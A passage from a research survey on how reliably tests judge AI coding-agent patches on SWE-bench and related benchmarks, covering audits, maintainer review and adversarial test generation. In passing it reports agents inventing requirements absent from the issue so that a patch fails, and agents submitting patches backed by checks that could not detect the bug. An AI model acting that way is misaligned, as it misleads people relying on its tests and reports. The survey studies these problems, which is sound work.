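A typical undecided case comes from the plotting library matplotlib. Saving a figure with Python's pickle module failed because one part of the figure, its canvas, can't be saved. CodeStory's patch drops the canvas before saving and leaves it empty after loading, whereas with the developers' fix it is still available. The issue report mentions only the error on saving, so it doesn't settle whether the canvas must be available after loading.

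### How many of the 877 are wrong?

The answer depends mostly on the 51 undecided patches. Let u be the share of them that are really wrong. The share of wrong patches in the sample is then (22 + 51u)/77. If the sample represents all 260 patches that differ, one can scale it up and add the 23 that only the project's own tests caught:

W(u) = [23 + 260 × (22 + 51u)/77] / 877.

The three agents made 1,500 attempts in total (500 tasks each), which gives the effect on their mean resolve rate:

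| Undecided patches | Wrong, of the 260 that differ | Wrong, of all 877 | Fall in resolve rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 28.6% | 11.1% | 6.5 |
| Half wrong | 61.7% | 20.9% | 12.2 |
| All wrong | 94.8% | 30.7% | 18.0 |

Wang and colleagues report only the low end, 11.0% and 6.4 points. The true figures could fall outside the range. With 77 patches, the shares in the sample could be off by about nine points either way. Both ends also count the 594 unflagged patches as correct, although GPT-4o-mini is a small model and may have missed differences that a stronger one would find. Without scaling up from the sample, the study identifies 79 wrong patches, or 9.0%, of which 68 failed the project's tests and 11 were found by the researchers by hand.

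The average fall of 14.56 points under SWE-ABS is well inside the table's range, and the fall of six to eight points under STING is near the bottom. Those studies used later agents, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the disagreement between them could be about details the issues leave open. More tests wouldn't resolve that, because someone would have to decide what the issue requires.

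### The AtCoder audit: confirming each fault

Programming contests leave much less open to interpretation, because each problem statement defines which inputs are legal and what the output must be. Hundreds of people may submit solutions to a problem, and the contest site AtCoder accepts those that pass all its hidden tests. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, looked for wrong submissions that AtCoder had accepted. They chose 106 problems with only one correct output per input and took up to 200 accepted C++ submissions for each, 20,375 in all.

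People wrote these submissions, and agents wrote the tests. The study therefore supports a method for checking test failures but gives no error rate for code written by agents.

The method has four parts:

1. **Tests written blind.** An agent receives the problem statement and one accepted solution, and builds a set of up to 50 inputs. It doesn't see the official tests or any of the submissions under study, so it can't tailor an input to one program.
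2. **Expected outputs by agreement.** Eight accepted solutions with clearly different code run on each input, and the majority answer becomes the expected output. The solution that the agent saw is one of the eight, but it can't decide the answer alone.
3. **A check for legal inputs.** For each problem, a language model writes a validator, a program that decides whether an input obeys the rules in the statement. The model sees only the statement, not the inputs that the validator will judge. The validator must accept every official test input and reject an empty one before anyone uses it.
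4. **Disputes.** If the expected output is in doubt, a slow but simple program that tries every possibility works out the answer.

With OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.4, the count of suspected faults shrank as follows:

| Stage | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted submissions that failed Codex's tests but seemed to pass the official ones | | 746 |
| The official tests had in fact caught them, as too slow | 10 | 736 |
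| The failure did not recur reliably | 7 | 729 |
| A vote among more submissions supported the suspect | 125 | 604 |
| The outputs differed only by rounding | 15 | 589 |

The 589 confirmed faults make up 2.9% of the submissions. The other 140 of the 729 repeatable failures (19%) were false alarms, even though the problem statements were exact and the expected outputs came from a vote among eight solutions. The wider vote overturned 125 of these failures, and 123 of them came from a single problem for which the eight chosen solutions had produced a wrong expected output. One wrong expected output can therefore lead a test to reject more than a hundred correct programs. On SWE-bench, the expected behavior is usually based on the reference fix alone.

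Xie and colleagues repeated the procedure with four other agents. Together the five agents exposed 906 faulty submissions, or 4.4% of the sample. The validators excluded another 1,094 submissions that had failed only on illegal inputs. Without them, the total could have more than doubled. The confirmed faults seem to be real. The researchers had a model write fresh solutions to the problems behind Codex's 589 faults, and these contradicted none of the expected outputs. One of the researchers also reviewed 203 of the 906 by hand and overturned none.

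A smaller experiment did use programs written by language models, for 41 recent problems from the site Codeforces. At least 63 of the 596 programs that passed the sample tests were faulty. But sample tests are just the few examples printed with a problem, so we can't use this rate to estimate how many patches are faulty after passing a full test suite.

The whole method would be hard to use on a software repository. A GitHub issue rarely defines the legal inputs, often allows several outputs, and usually has one accepted fix instead of hundreds. Patches from several agents could provide extra votes, but they may share a mistake. In the Codeforces experiment, programs written by language models voted on 1,795 expected outputs, and in 15 cases a wrong answer got more votes than the right one.

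### When the original tests are too strict

A benchmark's own tests can also reject correct patches. In its February 2026 audit of 138 Verified tasks, OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each task, and another team re-checked every fault they reported. Of the 138 tasks, 82 (59.4%) had serious flaws. In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests require a particular implementation detail, such as the function name in the pylint example. In another 26 (18.8%), they check for features that the task description omits. The remaining 7 (5.1%) have other faults. OpenAI's summary describes all 82 tasks as having tests that reject correct work, but only the 75 in the first two groups clearly fit that description.

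SymPy task 18199 belongs to the second group. The developers' pull request fixed three bugs in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that bug and then failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, so it was bound to find many overly strict tests. Still, if the engineers judged the 75 tasks correctly, at least 15% of the whole benchmark has such tests. The audit is a poor guide to tests that are too weak, because models tend to pass tasks with weak tests, and OpenAI would have left those tasks out.

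Aggarwal and Hu avoided this bias by having two language models rate all 500 tasks. Both models marked the tests as too strict in 117 tasks (23%). Among tasks that earlier reviews had settled, the pair flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those with fair tests. The settled tasks were clear cases, so the models may do worse on borderline ones, but 23% fits well with the minimum of 15%.

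If every patch that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests were correct, each of the top 30 agents would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or 6.6 to 12 percentage points. This is an upper bound, because loosened tests can also let wrong patches pass. When Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen tests that neither rater had flagged, most of the newly passing patches came from five tasks. In four of those tasks, the patches they read fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Still, the possible gain is of the same order as the losses under SWE-ABS and STING, so an agent's total score could be roughly right even if many of the verdicts on individual patches are wrong.

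A model can also pass a strict test by remembering details that are missing from the task description. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, Django 14725, require a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue doesn't specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for Verified, but withdrew the advice in July 2026 after a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents then investigated these under a researcher's supervision and confirmed faults in 200 (27.4% of the benchmark), while panels of five engineers found faults in 249 (34.1%). Some of these faults make the benchmark easier to pass rather than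 harsher. Weak tests were the fault the engineers named most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, twice as many as Dan and colleagues listed in their revision of the benchmark.

### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

A project's maintainers are best placed to settle open details, because they decide what goes into the code. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). They reviewed 296 patches by agents for 95 Verified issues, without being told which patches came from AI.

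The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the reference fixes and accepted only 68% of them, although their projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore divides each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. With this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 points below the test scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

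Some of the half of the patches that maintainers rejected may still work. Maintainers could reject a patch for failing to fix the issue, for breaking other code, or for poor quality, which includes wordy code and departures from the project's style. The agents also had a single attempt with no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figures may be out of date for current agents.

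METR found little sign of overly strict tests. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the hidden tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This is weak evidence that false rejections are rare, because the issues were not a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would be compatible with a rate of up to about 19%. In Aggarwal and Hu's study, 61% of failed patches passed loosened tests, but that figure covers only tasks whose tests had already been flagged as too strict, so it doesn't necessarily contradict METR's result.

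Reviewers also disagree with each other. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five developers per patch. All five agreed on only 118 (62%). None of them maintained the projects involved. METR's maintainers did, and they rejected about a third of the fixes that their own projects had merged. Human review is a better oracle than the reference fix for behaviour that an issue leaves open, but a single reviewer's verdict is quite unreliable.

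### What a rejection rate should disclose

Wu and colleagues propose a minimum record for studies of this kind, based on 33 earlier studies. The record should include the number of patches at every stage, because the same finding can produce very different percentages. The 22 wrong patches in the PatchDiff study are 28.6% of the patches the researchers inspected, 8.5% of those that differed from the reference fix and 2.5% of those that passed the original tests. Only the 28.6% is an error rate for its whole group, because nobody inspected the other patches.

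A report should also state where the expected outputs came from and whether the test writer saw the reference fix. In everyday maintenance no such fix exists yet, so a check that depends on one may do much worse. The report should say who decided which inputs were legal and how many tests or patches this removed. It should also give the rule for unstable tests, since PatchDiff records a difference even if a test fails only once in 20 runs. Undecided patches should be counted separately, because readers can't work out the range if a study silently groups them with the right or the wrong ones.

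The most important measure is how many correct patches the tests accept. The reference fix can't show this because the tests are designed to pass on it, so the sample has to include correct patches that solve the problem in other ways. Wu and colleagues give the example of PATCH-SIM, a tool that rejects a patch if it changes the execution of previously passing tests too much. It kept all 29 correct patches in a sample from automatic repair programs, but when its creators tried it on 194 patches by human developers, it rejected 16.

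## Can agents write tests that tell right patches from wrong ones?

Unlike SWE-ABS, STING and TestJack, an agent working on an open issue has no reference fix to check its tests against. It has only the issue, the faulty code and the project's existing tests, which rarely cover the reported problem. It must infer from the issue what correct code would do and write tests for that. These tests are useful as a second check only if they reject wrong patches and accept correct ones.

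### Failing before the fix and passing after it

*SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller et al., 2024) reverses the SWE-bench task. The agent receives the issue and the faulty code, and writes tests instead of a patch. The benchmark grades these tests using a reference fix that the agent never sees. An agent succeeds on a task if at least one of its tests fails on the faulty code and passes on the fixed code (a fail-to-pass test), and none of its tests fails on the fixed code.

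The best agent in the study, a version of SWE-agent running GPT-4, succeeded on 18.5% of 276 tasks. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025) reports that a later tool, e-Otter++, reached 52.5% on the same benchmark. Results still vary widely by method. By a similar standard, *REAgent* (2026) reports that 23% to 46% of its tests were correct, compared with 13% for a model prompted without further guidance.

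A fail-to-pass test must fail on the faulty code and pass on the reference fix, but it can still give the wrong verdict on other patches. In Django 12308, the administration pages displayed JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotation marks instead of double ones. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a generated test that tries one value, `{"foo": "bar"}`, and checks for double quotation marks. One patch that passes this test converts each value to JSON and displays the placeholder for empty fields if the conversion fails. The hidden tests also try a dictionary whose key is a pair of strings, which JSON doesn't allow. The old code displayed such values in Python's notation, but the patch replaces them with the placeholder.

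A fail-to-pass test can also be too strict, like the hidden pylint test that rejects any fix without a function called `get_annotation`. An agent that hasn't seen the reference fix can't copy names from it, but it may guess at behaviour that the issue leaves open. If the guess matches the reference fix, the test counts as a success despite being too strict.

Mündler and colleagues also used generated tests to filter patches. They had SWE-agent write a patch and tests for each issue, and kept the patch only if it passed all the tests. Precision, the share of kept patches that were correct according to the hidden tests, more than doubled to 47.8%. Recall, the share of correct patches that the filter kept, was only 20%. Without the filter, SWE-agent had resolved 50 issues, so the filter kept about 10 correct patches and 11 wrong ones, and discarded about 40 correct ones.

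By 2025 such filters worked much better. Ahmed and colleagues took patches for 449 tasks from Agentless, a repair system running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 229 of them were correct. Of the correct patches, 179 passed the tests generated by e-Otter++, as did 50 of the 220 wrong ones, so precision and recall were both 78%. With GPT-4o in place of Claude, 58 of the 176 patches that passed the generated tests (33%) failed the hidden tests.

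Both experiments ran each set of tests on a single patch, so they can't show how well the tests would work on other attempts at the same issue. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Mutation*, therefore had an agent make 2,636 wrong versions of the reference fixes for 800 tasks. Tests written with DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced the issue on 10.20% of tasks and caught 36.15% of the wrong versions that the projects' existing tests had missed. The wrong versions were unusually hard to catch because the researchers selected ones that more than three of ten generated test suites had missed. Across all the models they tried, the average detection rate was 39.81%, compared with 71.04% for wrong versions made with traditional mutation rules. The benchmark's only correct patch for each task is the reference fix, so it can't measure how many other valid patches the tests would reject.

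### SWEPatchTest: many patches for each issue

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, collected correct and wrong patches that agents had written. They started with 1,144 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine languages other than Python. A language model rated each task's official tests from 0 to 100, based on whether the assertions were strong enough to catch an incomplete fix and whether any checks depended on details of the reference code. They kept the 849 tasks that scored at least 80, subject to a manual review. They then removed tasks for which a panel of agents consistently wrote fail-to-pass tests, leaving 619.

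The candidate patches come from 23 models, ranging from Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-6 Astra. Lu and colleagues ran the official tests on every patch and labelled it correct if it passed and wrong if it failed. They removed near-duplicates and kept at most 128 patches with each label per task. This left 82,579 patches, 27,749 labelled correct and 54,830 labelled wrong. The average task has about 45 correct patches and 89 wrong ones.

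An agent writes one set of tests per task, and the benchmark runs it unchanged on the faulty code, the reference fix and every candidate. For task i, let g_i be 1 if the tests fail on the faulty code and pass on the reference fix, and 0 otherwise. Let w_i be the share of wrong patches that the tests reject, and c_i the share of correct patches that they accept. The four main rates are:

| Rate | Definition over the 619 tasks |
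|---|---|
| Reference recognised | mean of g_i |
| Wrong patches rejected | mean of w_i |
| Correct patches accepted | mean of c_i |
| Joint rate | share of tasks where g_i = w_i = c_i = 1 |

A run that times out or breaks for reasons unrelated to the patch's behaviour counts as neither an acceptance nor a rejection, so it can only lower the scores.

Each model worked in a coding agent, in most cases its own company's, such as Codex for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code for the Claude models. These are some of the results, in percent:

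| Model | Reference recognised | Wrong rejected | Correct accepted | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.29 | 88.57 | 50.20 | 9.21 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11 | 83.74 | 62.19 | 7.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17 | 85.91 | 66.76 | 7.11 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.12 | 80.24 | 40.64 | 5.98 |
| GLM-5.3 | 38.77 | 85.36 | 53.55 | 3.72 |

GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest joint rate, but its lead over the two Claude models in the table is not statistically significant. Its tests reject almost nine in ten wrong patches but accept only half of the correct ones. On the DeepSWE tasks, its tests reject 96.82% of wrong patches but accept only 34.26% of correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8 is more balanced, rejecting 74.12% of wrong patches and accepting 76.47% of correct ones, although its joint rate is only 5.49%.

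### Why the joint rate is so low

A joint rate of 9.21% means that GPT-5.6 Sol's tests made no mistakes on 57 of the 619 tasks. This standard is severe because the average task has 133 candidate patches and a single wrong verdict fails the task. If a set of tests judged each patch correctly 99% of the time, with independent mistakes, it would judge every patch in an average task correctly only about 26% of the time (0.99^133). Real mistakes tend to cluster, because many patches for an issue behave alike, so the true chance would be higher. Wu and colleagues point out that adding candidates can only lower the joint rate or leave it unchanged, so the rate is hard to interpret without the number of candidates.

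Removing easy tasks also lowered the scores. Ahmed and colleagues' older tools accepted 78% of correct patches on the ordinary mix of Verified tasks, compared with 50.20% for GPT-5.6 Sol on SWEPatchTest. The SWEPatchTest figures are therefore a poor estimate of how well generated tests would do on typical issues.

Even so, strict scoring only partly explains the low joint rate. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected every wrong patch on 47.66% of tasks and accepted every correct patch on 28.59%. If these two results were independent, both would occur on 13.6% of tasks. The joint rate, which also requires the tests to recognise the reference fix, is 9.21%. This is some evidence that tests strict enough to catch every wrong patch tend to reject correct ones too.

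The labels may also be wrong, because they come from the official tests. Wu and colleagues note that faulty patches the official tests miss are labelled correct, and valid patches those tests reject are labelled wrong. A generated test that judges either kind of patch properly then loses credit. Lu and colleagues' screening should have removed the worst official tests, but probably not all the bad ones. More than half of the 619 tasks come from SWE-bench Pro, where TestJack rejected many test-passing patches. If only one label in a hundred were wrong, at random, about three in four average-sized tasks would contain a mislabelled patch, and even perfect tests would fail the joint standard on those tasks.

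For example, in task 4774, the web server Caddy failed to start if its `default_bind` option, which sets the network addresses it uses, listed more than one address. The fix had to allow several addresses and still let individual sites override them. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference fix, but they rejected only 66.2% of the wrong patches and accepted only 49.1% of the correct ones.

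Lu and colleagues traced two of the disagreements. The generated tests accepted one patch labelled wrong because they don't check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do. The generated tests also rejected one patch labelled correct because they require an error if `default_bind` has no addresses. The issue specifies neither behaviour. The agent invented the error requirement, so that rejection looks like a mistake. But if the order of the addresses doesn't matter to users, the generated tests were right to accept the other patch, and the official tests were too strict.

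### What a filter would keep and lose

Suppose that a team has 1,000 patches by agents, 60% of them correct, and keeps only those that pass generated tests. Let p be the share of patches that are correct, c the share of correct patches that the tests accept, and w the share of wrong patches that they reject. If the tests give a verdict on every patch, the share of accepted patches that are correct is

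pc / (pc + (1 − p)(1 − w)).

For GPT-5.6 Sol this is 0.6 × 0.5020 / (0.6 × 0.5020 + 0.4 × 0.1143), or 86.8%. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.8 gives 81.6%:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches accepted, of 600 | 301 | 459 |
| Correct patches lost | 299 | 141 |
| Wrong patches accepted, of 400 | 46 | 104 |
| Share of accepted patches that are correct | 86.8% | 81.6% |

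Both filters improve considerably on the original 60%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rejects half of the correct patches. Claude Opus 4.8's keeps 158 more correct patches but also accepts 58 more wrong ones. On these figures, GPT-5.6 Sol's stricter tests are the better choice only if accepting a wrong patch does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

The trade-off gets worse as agents improve. If 900 of the 1,000 patches were correct, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would reject about 89 wrong patches and 448 correct ones, nearly half of the correct patches. The share of accepted patches that are correct would rise from 90% to 97.5%. Losing a correct patch matters less if the team has several attempts at the same issue and another correct one passes the tests.

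These numbers are illustrative. The published rates are averages over tasks, and a set of tests may accept every correct patch for one issue and none for another. The share of correct patches also varies between issues, so the real result could be better or worse. Runs without a verdict count as wrong verdicts, so 46 and 104 are upper limits on the number of wrong patches accepted at these rates.

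### Training a model to write better tests

Lu and colleagues also used their rates to choose training data. They trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 1.9 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from recordings of agents repairing code. They then made three more versions by adding recordings of DeepSeek-V4-Flash writing tests. One version used 2 billion tokens of recordings in which the tests recognised the reference fix. Another used 2 billion tokens chosen by how well the tests judged correct and wrong patches, and the third used 4 billion tokens chosen the same way. No repository appeared in both the training data and the benchmarks.

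The first four columns of results are SWEPatchTest rates, and the last three are resolve rates on repair benchmarks, averaged over four runs. All are percentages:

| Training data | Reference recognised | Wrong rejected | Correct accepted | Joint rate | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs only | 8.89 | 20.75 | 25.28 | 1.29 | 67.53 | 55.08 | 46.56 |
| Plus tests chosen by reference fix | 39.26 | 59.00 | 43.98 | 2.26 | 69.47 | 62.05 | 48.97 |
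| Plus tests chosen by patch verdicts | 40.39 | 64.37 | 50.27 | 3.23 | 70.24 | 63.02 | 49.18 |
| Plus twice as many chosen by patch verdicts | 41.20 | 72.14 | 51.62 | 3.88 | 71.84 | 63.30 | 50.70 |

The joint rate tripled from a very low start, rising from 8 tasks to 24. This equals the 3.88% achieved by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model that wrote the training examples. With the same amount of data, choosing tests by patch verdicts raised the joint rate from 14 tasks to 20, but a difference that small could be due to chance. The shares of wrong patches rejected and correct patches accepted rose by five to six points, which is better evidence that choosing tests this way helps.

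Learning to write tests also seems to have made the model better at repair. With the most test data, its resolve rate rose by 4.3 points on Verified, 8.2 on Multilingual and 4.1 on Pro. On Verified, it needed an average of 81 steps instead of 107. But choosing the tests by patch verdicts added less than one point on each benchmark over choosing them by the reference fix. The study had no comparison model trained on an equal amount of extra repair data, so some of the improvement may come simply from more training.

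### What agents check while they work

Agents often write tests during a repair without being specifically told to, but many of these files contain few actual checks. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six models on the 500 Verified tasks. In the five models that wrote enough test files to compare, statements that print a value outnumbered assertions. A printed value can help the model understand the code, but the model still has to decide whether the value is right. Across models, writing more test files didn't go with better results. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them on 97.6% of tasks and resolved 63.4%, while GPT-5.2 wrote them on 2.4% and resolved 71.8%.

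Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, measured how often a passing check is related to the bug. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 110 tasks, half from SWE-bench Verified and half from SWE-rebench, a collection of more recent GitHub issues. Each time the agent ran a check after its first edit to the code, they saved the files. They later separated the agent's test code from its changes to the program and ran the same check on the original faulty code and on the developers' fix.

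Suppose the bug is that dates appear in the wrong format for some countries. A check that the function returns a string will pass on the agent's patch, but it would have passed on the faulty code too. Over 643 runs, Xu and Wu found 2,548 passing checks that they could compare in this way:

| On the faulty code | On the developers' fix | Number of checks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | 1,007 | 39.5% |
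| Fails | Fails | 370 | 14.5% |
| Passes | Passes | 1,141 | 44.8% |
| Passes | Fails | 30 | 1.2% |

Of the passing checks, 46.0% also passed on the faulty code, so they gave no evidence that the agent had fixed the bug. Most of these are still useful for showing that the patch hasn't broken something else. More worryingly, in 23.8% of ordinary runs the agent submitted a patch with passing checks, none of which could detect the bug. The true share may be somewhat lower, because Xu and Wu left out checks the agent ran before its first edit.

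Checks that do detect the bug can still be too strict. Of the 1,377 that failed on the faulty code, 26.9% also failed on the developers' fix. A team that used the checks that failed on both to judge patches would reject a fix that the project had accepted.

Xu and Wu then tested whether agents would check their work better if they knew which checks were uninformative. In one group of runs, after a check passed, the agent received a message showing the result of the same check on the faulty code. In another, it received only a general reminder to consider whether its checks addressed the reported behaviour. With no message, 23.8% of runs ended without a check that could detect the bug, compared with 21.4% with the reminder and 13.6% with the result from the faulty code.

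The better checks didn't lead to noticeably better patches. Resolve rates were 65.9%, 66.0% and 66.8%, and the estimated effect of the specific message compared with the reminder ranged from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 4.7. Across all runs, the kinds of checks an agent had run helped predict whether it would resolve the issue, but this may be because agents find it easier to write a good check for a bug they already understand.

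The benefit of the specific message may also depend on the model. In a smaller trial on 20 tasks with GPT-5.6 Terra, the reminder reduced the share of runs without a useful check by 7.5 percentage points, and adding the result from the faulty code had no detectable further effect. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to plan its work first and verify it before submitting, 8.3% of its runs on those tasks lacked a useful check even without any messages, compared with 18.9% when it worked freely.

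## Do adversarial tests help agents produce better patches?

After a test rejects a wrong patch, the agent still has to write a better one, and it may not be able to. Wu and colleagues describe an example from older repair programs. Opad, a tool that looks for crashes and memory errors, rejected 321 of 427 patches that researchers had labelled wrong, but adding it to a repair program called SPR led to only one more correct repair.

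Several recent systems use adversarial tests while the agent is still working. One agent writes a patch and another writes tests meant to break it. The first agent then revises the patch, and the second looks for new weaknesses. In some systems, a selector then chooses among all the patches written along the way. The tests could help the agent fix a wrong patch, or help the selector find a correct one that the agent had already written.

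### InfCode: a loop with a selector

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *InfCode*, applied this idea to GitHub issues. Their system never sees the reference fix, and works as follows:

1. A test agent reads the issue and writes tests that reproduce the fault.
2. A code agent writes a patch that passes them.
3. The test agent goes back to the issue, looks for cases it missed, and adds harder tests.
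4. If the patch fails the new tests, the code agent revises it and the test agent tries again. If the patch passes, the loop ends. It also ends after a fixed number of rounds.
5. A selector agent runs the patches from all rounds and chooses one.

With the model DeepSeek-V3, InfCode resolved 121 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. The best earlier system with the same model, KGCompass, had resolved 110. Without the adversarial rounds, InfCode resolved 109, so the rounds added 12 tasks, or 4 percentage points. (The paper's text gives InfCode's total as 118, which would make the gain 9 tasks.) Without the selector, which chooses among patches, InfCode resolved 97. That drop of 24 tasks is twice the drop from removing the adversarial rounds.

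A gain of 12 tasks could be partly luck. If k tasks had different results with and without the adversarial rounds, chance alone would typically produce a net difference of about √k. A difference of 12 is convincing only if it is at least about twice that, which means k must be below about 37. k can't be calculated from the totals.

Li and colleagues found in their logs that the test agent sometimes invented requirements that weren't in the issue, just to make the patch fail. The code agent then changed the patch to meet them. This may be one reason the selector is so important, since it can return to a patch from before the bad test.

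InfCode also resolved 397 of the 500 Verified tasks with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, three more than the leader at the time, which used a different model. There was no run without the adversarial rounds, so this result is almost no evidence of whether those rounds help. Both benchmarks score patches with the original hidden tests. If the loop makes a patch handle a case those tests don't cover, the score stays the same, so the benefit could be larger than 4 points.

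### AdverMCTS: attacking programs that disagree

Contest problems make it easier to measure what the attacker adds. In Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AdverMCTS*, a model called the solver sees a problem and at most five public tests, and hidden tests decide its score. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that builds a tree of partial solutions and spends most of its effort on the promising branches. Here each branch adds a step of reasoning. From a point s in the tree, the solver takes the step a with the highest value of

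Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is how well programs from that branch have scored so far, P is the probability the language model gives the step, and N is the number of visits. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours steps it has rarely tried.

Each new branch produces a complete program, which enters a shared pool if it passes the public tests and all the adversarial tests found so far. The attacker searches its own tree of test ideas. It reads the programs in the pool, proposes several inputs, and keeps the one on which the programs' outputs differ most. A language model acting as arbiter then reads the problem and decides which output is right, or discards the input as invalid or ambiguous. Programs with the wrong output lower the value of the branches they came from. At the end, the system ranks all its programs by public tests and breaks ties with the adversarial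 tests.

Li and colleagues tried several versions with a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 problems from each of two collections, APPS and TACO. The figures are the percentages of problems solved:

| Tests used during the search | APPS | TACO |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests only | 43.4 | 31.0 |
| Plus adversarial tests, with expected outputs set by majority vote | 43.7 | 32.7 |
| Plus adversarial tests by an attacker that can't see the programs | 46.0 | 34.7 |
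| Plus adversarial tests, full method | 49.7 | 38.0 |
| All the hidden tests | 55.3 | 43.7 |

The first row is the right baseline because it uses the same kind of search without an attacker. Adversarial tests improve on it by 6.2 points on APPS and 7.0 on TACO. (The ICML slides give 11.0 and 4.0 for the same comparison, which doesn't match the paper's results.) The last row shows what the search could achieve with nearly perfect checking, and adversarial tests close a little over half of the gap between the baseline and that row. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain, because the full method solved more problems with 16 rounds of search than the baseline did with 32, while generating less text.

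Almost all of the benefit on APPS disappears if a majority vote sets the expected outputs. On TACO, only 38% of the tests labelled by vote were valid, compared with 80% of those labelled by the arbiter. Wrong programs often contain the same error, so their output can win the vote even when other programs are correct. If all the programs return the same wrong output, the attacker has no difference to detect and doesn't produce a test.

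Even with the arbiter, the tests caught only 165 of 291 wrong programs that had passed the public tests, and they rejected about 44 of 273 correct ones. Giving the attacker a second round of search raised the score on the hardest APPS problems from 31% to 36%, but further rounds brought little gain or lowered it. Li and colleagues suggest that a longer search finds inputs that make the programs give different outputs but are barely valid or hard to judge.

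An arbiter would probably make more mistakes on GitHub issues, which leave more open than contest problems do.

### SwingArena: a contest without a control group

*SwingArena* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which one model, the submitter, writes a patch for a GitHub issue and another, the reviewer, writes a test to break it. The benchmark then runs both through the project's continuous integration system, which compiles the code and runs tests and style checks on every proposed change. The submitter gains a point if its patch passes everything and loses one otherwise. The reviewer gains a point if the patch fails its test and loses one if the reference fix fails it. The models swap roles over ten rounds.

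The study covers 400 issues in C++, Python, Rust and Go, and compares GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3. It has no condition in which a submitter works without a reviewer, so it can't show whether adversarial tests improve patches. Its only ablation removes the component that finds relevant code for the models.

The published win rates are also hard to use. Xu and colleagues define a win as a patch that passes every check, including the reviewer's test, and report win rates of 89% to 100%. But the submitters' patches passed only 54% to 68% of the ordinary checks on average. A patch that passes everything has a pass rate of 100%, so the share of such patches can't be higher than the average pass rate. In all 16 pairings of models, the win rate equals

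1 − (reviewer's pass rate − submitter's pass rate),

so it seems to come from this formula and not from a count of wins.

The reviewer's pass rate, the share of its tests that the project's reference fix passes, is more informative. It ranged from 59% to 72%, so the reference fix failed 28% to 41% of the tests. Using those tests to revise a patch would therefore be risky. The models are old, and newer ones write better tests.

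### Adversarial tests as training data

Adversarial tests can also help train a model before it starts work. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) takes its idea from Codeforces, where contestants can "hack" a rival's program by submitting an input that breaks it. Its agent reads a program, runs small experiments on it to find a weakness, and writes an input to exploit that weakness. The problem's standard solution supplies the expected output. As in the AtCoder audit, a validator checks the inputs. A separate checker judges the outputs, since some problems have several right answers.

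The agent first attacks the validator and checker. For one problem, the existing validator rejected memory blocks of size 1, the smallest the problem allowed, so no test could use them. After repairing such faults, Shi and colleagues added adversarial inputs to a collection of contest problems. On ordinary problems, the share of wrong programs that the tests rejected rose from 86% to 96%. The method partly guarantees this rise, because the agent aimed its inputs at wrong programs from the same collection.

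A better test of their value is what a model learns from them. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, giving it a reward only when a program passed every test for a problem. One version trained with the original tests and another with the strengthened ones. They then tried both on 287 problems from AtCoder, a different contest site. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of problems solved at the first attempt:

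| Training | Easy (67) | Medium (68) | Hard (152) | All (287) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 61 | 43 | 18 | 122 (42.5%) |
| Original tests | 63 | 40 | 23 | 126 (43.9%) |
| Strengthened tests | 63 | 45 | 26 | 134 (46.7%) |

Training with the strengthened tests led to eight more solved problems, a gain of 2.8 points, and six more when the model had five attempts per problem. Some gain is expected because weak tests reward faulty programs, but a difference this small could easily come from chance in training. The repaired validators and checkers may also explain part of it. The result is weak evidence that stronger tests would help train agents that work on repositories, although learning to write tests did seem to improve repair in the SWEPatchTest study.

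### A test used for revision is weaker evidence

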